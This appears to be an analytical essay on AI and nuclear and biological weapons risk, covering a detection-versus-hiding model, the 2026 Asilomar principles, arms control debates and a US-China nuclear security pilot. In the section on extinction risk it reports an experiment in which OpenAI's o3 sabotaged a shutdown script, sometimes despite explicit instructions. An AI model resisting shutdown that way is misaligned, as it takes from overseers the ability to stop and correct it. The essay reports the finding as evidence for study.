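The large early upgrades, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", add 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and make detection more precise. In the Limited case, D reaches 82 while P ends the decade at 80, so the hiders never get ahead. In the Disruptive case, P takes a lasting lead only after year 7. In the Transformative case, the upgrades delay P's lead by about four months, from year 1.1 to year 1.4, which makes little difference at 0.045 a year.

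The earlier cases assume that the number of attempts stays the same whatever the technology. In the opportunism cases, more states try as hiding gets easier. The rate of attempts rises as P's lead grows, reaching two and a half times its normal level at a 40-point lead and approaching four times that level, or 0.20 a year, when the lead is very large. Allison and Herzog have in mind two or three additional states that had previously been deterred. In the Transformative case, this raises the expected number of undetected attempts to 1.44, which gives a 76% chance of at least one.

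Large upgrades reduce that to 0.90, although they achieved almost nothing in the same case without opportunism. The reduction comes from fewer attempts rather than more detection. Late in the decade, P leads by 61 points with ordinary upgrades and by 38 with large ones, and the chance of detection is at its 10% minimum in both cases. But fewer states make an attempt when the lead is smaller, so there are about 0.12 attempts a year rather than 0.18. The benefit depends on governments being deterred by a detection system that would nearly always miss them. That might happen if they overestimate the system, but the model can't show whether they would.

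### The policy conclusion

Allison and Herzog call the result a strategic fork. If enabling technology improves at a moderate pace, early spending on detection can contain the risk. They propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative, in which governments, the IAEA, the CTBTO and technology companies would fund new sensors and inspection software, test ways a state might cheat, and get useful tools into service quickly. They think inspection agencies will have to operate more like startups than bureaucracies, and they also want treaties to let technical bodies revise inspection methods as technology changes.

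If P doubles in much less than a year, better detection comes too late. Governments would then have to slow the spread of the enabling technology, for example through export controls covering AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. They would also have to give states fewer reasons to want a bomb, for example by offering security assurances.

The arithmetic supports the last of these most strongly. Attempts are a multiplier in the formula, so halving them halves the risk at any speed of AI progress. The value of slowing AI depends more on how much detection improves in the extra time. Stretching the doubling time from seven months to 25 cuts the expected number from 0.40 to 0.26 with ordinary detection upgrades, but from 0.39 to 0.13 with large ones. The model does not address whether export controls could slow AI that much, or what it would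 cost to try.

### How far to trust the numbers

Allison and Herzog present the model as a heuristic rather than a forecast, for comparing policies when nobody knows how fast either side will improve. They offer a browser version so that readers can try other assumptions. Treating the model as a heuristic is right, because they chose most of its inputs for plausibility.

The starting scores matter more than the article suggests. According to a note, the simulations are robust to changes in the initial gap as long as detection starts ahead. This is true of the ranking of the three AI cases, but not of the numerical results. If D started at 60 instead of 50, with the same ordinary upgrades, P would not take the lead in the Limited case until about year 8.3, and the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from 0.17 to about 0.08. Nobody can say which starting score is right, because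 neither measures anything observable.

Two estimates give some support to the rate of 0.05 attempts a year. About ten technologically advanced members of the NPT have mastered the whole nuclear fuel cycle but have no nuclear weapons. If each had a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in a given year, the expected total would be 0.05 a year. Allison and Herzog also count four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, gives two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. The estimates support each other less than their closeness suggests, because the 0.5% is a guess, Syria was never one of the ten advanced states, and the count omits any programmes that stayed hidden.

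The article also contains a few mistakes, but they do not change the main results. The first version of the detection formula has a sign reversed, and an appendix repeats the error. With the sign reversed, a bigger lead for the hiders would make detection more likely, and faster AI would lower the risk. The later version, given above, is correct and fits the published figures.

A table of "elasticities" is also mislabelled. It is supposed to show how much the risk changes when the index rises by one point, but the values are each scenario's percentage difference from the Disruptive baseline of 0.261. The value for Transformative AI, for instance, is 0.543 because 0.403 is 54% more than the baseline. Allison and Herzog cite this table as evidence for the strategic fork, but the comparison between ordinary and large upgrades is enough to support the fork without it.

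A third slip matters more for policy. According to the article, raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. But under its formula, the share of attempts that escape detection would fall from 90% to 85%, which cuts the risk by about 6%. Allison and Herzog recommend raising the floor as one of the two most effective measures, but on these numbers a five-point rise would do little. The case for the other measure, reducing the temptation to seize an opportunity, is much stronger.

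### What if AI improves faster still?

AI has already advanced faster than the article's fastest case, at least in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of METR's data, that length was growing about tenfold a year in 2026 on mostly software tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Before 2024 it grew threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months, which is close to what Allison and Herzog assumed.

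Putting 3.6 months into the model raises g from 1.19 to 2.31. P then takes the lead after 0.55 years instead of 1.07, which raises the expected number from 0.40 to about 0.43. The expected number can't exceed 0.45, the result if P led for ten full years, or 1.8 with opportunism. Large upgrades would no longer help at all at the normal rate of attempts, because when the first one arrived in year 1 and raised D to 62, P would already be at 80.

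Doubling the speed of AI progress has surprisingly little effect because P can only rise from 20 to 120, which takes fewer than three doublings, so the seven-month case already produces nearly all the risk the model allows. The more important assumption is that states' ability to hide a weapons programme doubles when AI's skill at software doubles.

That assumption is hard to believe. A 3.6-month doubling time from the 2025 baseline would cut the world's chance of detecting a new secret programme to about 10% by the end of 2026. Yet a state would still have to obtain uranium, build a plant and run it without anyone noticing, and progress in software does not make those things twice as easy every few months.

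Software is also unusually well suited to AI. A computer can often check immediately whether a program works, so a model can learn from many attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Running an industrial process in secret is one of those tasks, because mistakes can take months to show up and may break scarce equipment. P also covers manufacturing tools that have improved much more slowly than AI, but the Transformative case assumes that everything in P improves as fast as its fastest-improving component.

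### Can states absorb the technology?

A more basic objection is that a state may acquire a technology without being able to use it. Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, made this argument before the model appeared, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. He points out that a state must first gain access to a technology, then put it to use, then fit it into an existing programme. The last two steps can fail because the technology is complex, experienced people are scarce or the programme is badly run. Other states also respond with export controls, sabotage and closer monitoring. He expects the net effect of new technology on the spread of nuclear weapons to be small.

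His main example is the Khan network, which did less damage to nonproliferation than might have been expected. Khan stole plans for enrichment equipment from the European company Urenco, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the plans were incomplete and came without the designers' know-how. By one estimate that Montgomery cites, Pakistan took six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed their own. The network's customers had similar trouble. Because the customers all used the same parts, American and British intelligence agencies could track the shipments, and the agencies had thoroughly infiltrated the network by the time they intercepted a cargo in 2003. North Korea did much better with the technology, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, which it had not obtained through Khan.

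Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's cases concern hardware, and that AI spreads differently. Ordinary businesses already use AI, so most states will have people who know how to work with it, and it can provide some of the know-how that Khan's customers lacked. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a secret weapons programme cannot test an idea within minutes or absorb many failures the way a drone pilot can. Allison and Herzog are more convincing when they say that know-how was a large part of what Khan's customers were missing. If AI can supply it, the Khan case is a poor guide to future programmes.

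Montgomery's point about the response of other states is harder to fit into the model, because D rises on fixed dates, whatever the hiders do. Allison and Herzog say that detection improves after crises, so the discovery of one AI-assisted programme ought to trigger an upgrade. Because the model leaves this out, it probably overstates the risk late in the decade. But governments can respond only to what they have found. In the Khan case they had physical parts to follow, whereas a design that a state produces at home with AI leaves less of a trail. Montgomery notes, though, that 3D-printing an enrichment plant's parts does not reduce the heat it gives off.

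Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, reached a conclusion close to Montgomery's by a different method. Natasha Bajema is a colleague of Herzog's at CNS, and Mara Zarka works at the VCDNP in Vienna, which published the study. Over a year they surveyed and interviewed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, many of them advisers to governments, and discussed the results at a workshop. They concluded that AI's effect is "evolutionary". For nuclear weapons, they expect it to make existing work more efficient without opening the field to newcomers. AI cannot produce enriched uranium or plutonium, and it does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a programme.

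This only partly conflicts with Allison and Herzog. Bajema and Zarka also report that AI would help capable states most, since they have the experts and data to use it well, and that it might make their work harder to detect when combined with robotics or 3D printing. Allison and Herzog had these states in mind when they set the rate of attempts. A shortage of fissile material stops newcomers, but it is much less of an obstacle for a state that already owns an enrichment plant. Such a state refrains from building a bomb mainly because it doesn't want one or fears getting caught.

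Bajema and Zarka emphasize the first of these reasons, and criticize other research for studying what AI makes possible but neglecting what states intend. The opportunism cases depend on the second. If states mostly refrain because they see no use for a bomb, or trust an ally to protect them, then a large lead for P might tempt very few of them, and the figure of 1.44 is far too high.

Bajema and Zarka say their assessment could change. They expect the need for human know-how to fall faster if models come to match experts in every field and start advancing science on their own, or if AI learns to do physical work through robots. They recommend establishing a baseline for what current models can contribute to weapons work and regularly testing new models against it. These tests would cover only part of what P represents, but they would give its growth rate a basis other than how quickly AI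 learns to write software.

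## Arms control for AI and the Asilomar process

CNS hired Herzog in 2024, partly to help edit *The Nonproliferation Review*, and he is now its editor-in-chief. The journal's 2026 volume includes a special issue on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Herzog also directs the centre's new Vermont office, on Middlebury College's campus. According to New Frontiers, he was to be based there from autumn 2026. He described the office as a place for research and undergraduate teaching. He planned courses on weapons of mass destruction and AI, and hoped to take a class to Vienna to meet experts from the IAEA and the CTBTO.

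On 8 and 9 April 2026, CNS held a conference called "Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares" at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California. More than 100 people attended from universities, think tanks, governments, the US national laboratories and AI companies. The organisers wanted them to start working out restraints on AI in the nuclear and biological fields before a crisis occurred. They intended the meeting to be the first in a series, the Asilomar process.

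They chose the site for its history. In 1975, biologists met there to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. Many of the biologists depended on government grants, so when the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976, it could make compliance a condition of funding. The new process lacks that advantage because AI companies raise their money elsewhere.

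*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), published in June, sets out seven principles that resulted from the conference. Its five authors, Allison Berke, Herzog, Yanliang Pan, William Potter and Douglas Shaw, were the conference's secretariat. They drew on the discussions but adopted the text in their own name, so it doesn't commit the participants or their employers to anything.

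Two of the principles, on human control of nuclear weapons and on the duties of AI developers, make the most specific demands. The other five are broader:

- AI must strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
- AI governance must support nonproliferation and strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first.
- People must remain accountable for judgements that AI helps inspectors to make, and must protect inspection software from cheats who could use it to learn how to avoid detection.
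- Governance must include the whole world, and limits on access to dangerous capabilities should come with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting them.
- AI must not enable disinformation about nuclear and biological weapons, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The advice to reduce the reasons for wanting weapons matches the policy that Allison and Herzog's 2025 model supports most strongly.

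### Human control of nuclear weapons

The principle on nuclear use is that AI must not initiate, authorize or otherwise cause it. Governments can easily agree with most of that. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have willingly disavowed the idea of an algorithm launching a weapon but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

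The harder problem arises before the decision. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated system that collects data from satellites and radars, concludes that an attack is under way and recommends a response to the national leader. A human is still "in the loop" but knows only what the system reports. People also tend to defer too much to computers, which researchers call automation bias.

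Lin's best example is a false alarm from November 1979, when a training tape somehow got into an operational American warning computer. He thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic training tape contains the data a real attack would produce. To spot the mistake, someone had to consider information other than the sensor data.

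Berke and colleagues therefore want people to be able to review and override AI outputs even when they have very little time. They also want civilian and military authorities to be able to audit both the data and the logic of any AI system that supports nuclear decisions. Auditing the logic would be difficult because, as Lin explains, an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally can't turn into rules they understand. Read strictly, the principle would keep today's most capable models out of nuclear decision support. That might be a good outcome, but it isn't explicit in the principle.

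It also says that governments should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems, with or without AI, only when someone has shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. This puts the burden of proof on the military, and it's hard to see how anyone could meet it. If AI and better sensors made it possible to find submarines carrying nuclear missiles, one side might see this as protection while the other feared losing its ability to retaliate. With no record of nuclear wars to learn from, each government would have to rely on exercises and judgement, and would probably decide in favour of its own system.

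Governments also disagree about terminology. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* reports that Russia has opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define it. Yet Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its own nuclear forces. Lin prefers "meaningful human control" even without a firm definition, because it makes people ask what the human is supposed to do.

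He also offers some tests that a government could apply on its own. AI is less risky where mistakes have small consequences, people have time to check the output, there is a known right answer to check it against, and the rest of the system can work without it. Using AI to predict when a missile part will need replacing does well on these tests, while using it to recommend what to do during a crisis does badly.

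### What AI companies owe

The principle on developers gives them a "special responsibility" because they may create a dangerous capability before governments are ready for it. They should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether a model makes weapons easier to build or more tempting to use, and support stronger oversight as the risk grows. Berke and colleagues call the companies "geopolitical actors" and say their legal, financial and institutional obligations should put preventing extinction risks first.

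The same five people explain why in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The day before the conference, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Several other leading companies had recently added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. Companies usually notice such capabilities first, but weapons experts are better placed to judge how dangerous they are. Herzog and colleagues add that companies have often stopped short of restricting models that make money.

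The principle sets no threshold at which a company must hold back a model, and it doesn't require an outside assessor. It calls for assessments before release, but a company may use a model internally, or have it stolen, well before then. The principle needs more development than most of the others, and Herzog and colleagues say that AI companies, governments and international organisations can turn each principle into new practices.

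### Why AI fits badly with treaties

Herzog's earlier proposals relied on things that inspectors could detect, such as the tremors from a nuclear explosion or a large enrichment plant full of special equipment. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that AI doesn't suit treaties of this kind, which limit capabilities that states can define and monitor. AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes, such as a laboratory or a warning centre. The danger depends much less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions it influences.

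They draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why states find it easier to limit some technologies than others. Restraint is harder when outsiders can't easily distinguish military from civilian uses, and when the technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both problems. An inspector with enough access to check how a government used AI would probably see many other secrets too.

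Existing agreements are also in poor shape. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The NPT review conference that spring failed to agree on a final document, and negotiators had already removed all language on AI from the draft. The Biological Weapons Convention still lacks effective verification. Shaw and colleagues therefore turn to anticipatory arms control, or early restraint, which Kunertova specialized in at ETH.

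Lin is more pessimistic about agreements between states. He considers a pact in which nuclear powers promise not to deploy AI that would help them destroy each other's forces in a first strike. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but not software. Inspectors would do little better, because they would need to examine the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that no such pact could be verified, even with highly intrusive inspections, and that states shouldn't depend on one.

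Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They point out that a single model can draft a legal brief, write phishing emails and help design proteins without any change that an inspector could see. (They say that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) They also expect that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies broke it. In their view, China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They instead want the United States to deny China and other adversaries advanced chips, the tools to make them, cloud computing and skilled people.

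Dodge and Hochberg's proposal undercuts part of their objection. They say that neither computing power nor trained models can be inspected or capped, yet export controls work only if governments can track chips and chipmaking equipment. If officials can follow a shipment well enough to stop it, they can count at least some of the hardware. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that controls are evaded, and they give good examples of smuggling and of Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. But evasion weakens their own policy too. Counting chips would not reveal what the chips were doing, so Lin's narrower objection still holds.

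Perry World House accepts that such obstacles are real but thinks people often overstate them. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement reached now could still be useful even if AI changes every few months. Because much of AI is commercial, its standards and testing methods are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than those of a secret weapons programme. This is a good answer for armed forces, but it helps less with the release of new models to the public. According to Dodge and Hochberg, large technology companies were offering the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 within days or weeks of its release in January 2025.

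### Between extinction and the "bomb in a cave"

How much restraint is worthwhile depends on the danger in question. Shaw and colleagues think the debate has split into two camps. One, often called "doomerism", sees AI as a possible cause of human extinction or of people losing control over their future. The other asks whether a terrorist group or a weak state could use AI to build a "bomb in a cave". Shaw and colleagues say most of the nuclear and biological risk may lie between these two scenarios.

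For nuclear weapons, they are probably right about the cave. A bomb requires fissile material and precision manufacturing, and a usable arsenal also needs missiles or aircraft and a command system. Bajema and Zarka likewise expected AI to help capable states more than newcomers. Shaw and colleagues are more concerned that advanced states could use AI to get past technical bottlenecks, that nuclear powers could design more sophisticated warheads, or that leaders could come to believe they had a brief chance to strike. Slovic and Lin (2026) support the last of these worries in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, arguing that current AI could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information.

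The argument works less well for biology, as Shaw and colleagues partly concede. Some laboratories now run experiments for customers who control them remotely. With help from advanced AI, designing something dangerous might feel more like following guided steps than doing specialist work. Much of the risk from biological weapons may therefore come from inexperienced users, the people at whom companies have aimed the restrictions on their models.

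The claim about "most" risks is also a judgement about where to look, rather than a measurement. Shaw and colleagues describe many plausible dangers in the middle, but they don't estimate how likely each one is or how many people it would kill. One unlikely event that killed everybody could outweigh the whole list. They call extinction "speculation", but to set it aside they would need to show that it is extremely unlikely.

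Herzog and his co-authors' principles describe nuclear and biological weapons as extinction risks that existed before AI and that AI must not make worse. They don't discuss people losing control of AI systems outside nuclear decisions. Dodge and Hochberg are hostile to arms control, but they give this problem more attention. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven. The setting was artificial, so the result is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it is some evidence that the problem deserves a place in the Asilomar discussions.

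### A forum for voluntary restraint

Shaw and colleagues propose a standing forum where AI companies, governments and weapons experts would meet regularly. They argue that each group sees only part of the problem. International summits on AI safety and on military AI have reached many countries, but nuclear and biological weapons can be overlooked among their other subjects. Treaty conferences move slowly because they work by consensus. The proposed forum is modeled partly on the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists together during the Cold War and later won the Nobel Peace Prize.

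A forum like this avoids several of the critics' objections. Lin's objection concerns agreements in which each side's safety depends on the other keeping its word. A company doesn't need to inspect a rival's computers before refusing to release a model that helps design pathogens, and a government can keep AI away from its own launch decisions. Lin recommends that governments do the latter and welcomes unofficial talks between experts from nuclear powers. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, also objects to agreements between states, calling proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

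Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible, so their worry about falling behind does apply to voluntary restraint. It is a stronger objection to some restraints than to others. A country loses little by stopping its companies' models from giving advice on pathogens, but it could lose a lot by delaying a powerful general model. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires some restraint, since American companies would have to stop selling AI to certain foreign customers.

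A more serious difficulty is that other companies may not hold back. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology. It also compares AI to a larger supply of physics PhDs, who can make weapons easier to acquire but aren't regulated like weapons. This comparison goes too far, because a company can control its model's answers in a way that a university can't control its graduates'. But the point about access is right, because once one developer has published a capable model for anyone to download, the caution of the others matters much less.

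Restraint can still give people time to prepare. Dodge and Hochberg complain that Anthropic only delayed the spread of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but a delay lets defenders repair software before attackers have the same tool. Allison and Herzog also wanted time to improve detection. A delay would be worth less in biology if nobody used it to strengthen defences.

Shaw and colleagues write that several states and leading AI companies have endorsed continuing the process, but they don't name them. Supporting more meetings is also a much smaller step than accepting the principles. They acknowledge that many companies and investors don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. CNS plans a second Asilomar conference for April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The organisers want more companies and countries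 to take part because they think rules made mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. It would be a real advance if a company there publicly accepted a specific limit on what it would release.

### A small experiment with China

Herzog also wrote an essay for the journal's special issue, *From Proliferation to Restraint* (2026), that takes what he calls a "process-based approach" to AI and weapons of mass destruction. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says the essay is about the many ways AI is reshaping the politics of these weapons. The term "process-based" suggests the same approach as Asilomar, with regular talks that can adjust restraints as the technology changes instead of limits fixed once in a treaty.

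Herzog makes a more concrete proposal for China in *How Nuclear Security Can Help Bring the US and China Together on AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He suggests a six-month pilot project in which the two countries would test whether AI can improve the protection of civilian nuclear materials and facilities against theft, sabotage and terrorism. AI was already on their diplomatic agenda, as one of the planned topics for Xi's White House visit in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

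Nuclear security is a sensible place to start because neither government wants terrorists to get nuclear material, and the two have cooperated on it before. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a training centre that the two countries built together about 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao signed the agreement for it in January 2011. The centre opened in 2016 and trains people to protect nuclear material. A pilot like this wouldn't require either side to give up a weapon or trust the other to keep a promise about military AI, so Lin's objection hardly applies.

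Dodge and Hochberg argue that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, sometimes helped countries' weapons programmes, and that international cooperation on AI could spread AI in the same way. A security system also reveals something about the weaknesses of the site it protects. Cooperating countries could reduce both risks by testing commercial software at a training site with no real nuclear material. They would have to stage break-ins anyway, because real thefts are too rare for six months of ordinary operation to show whether the software works.
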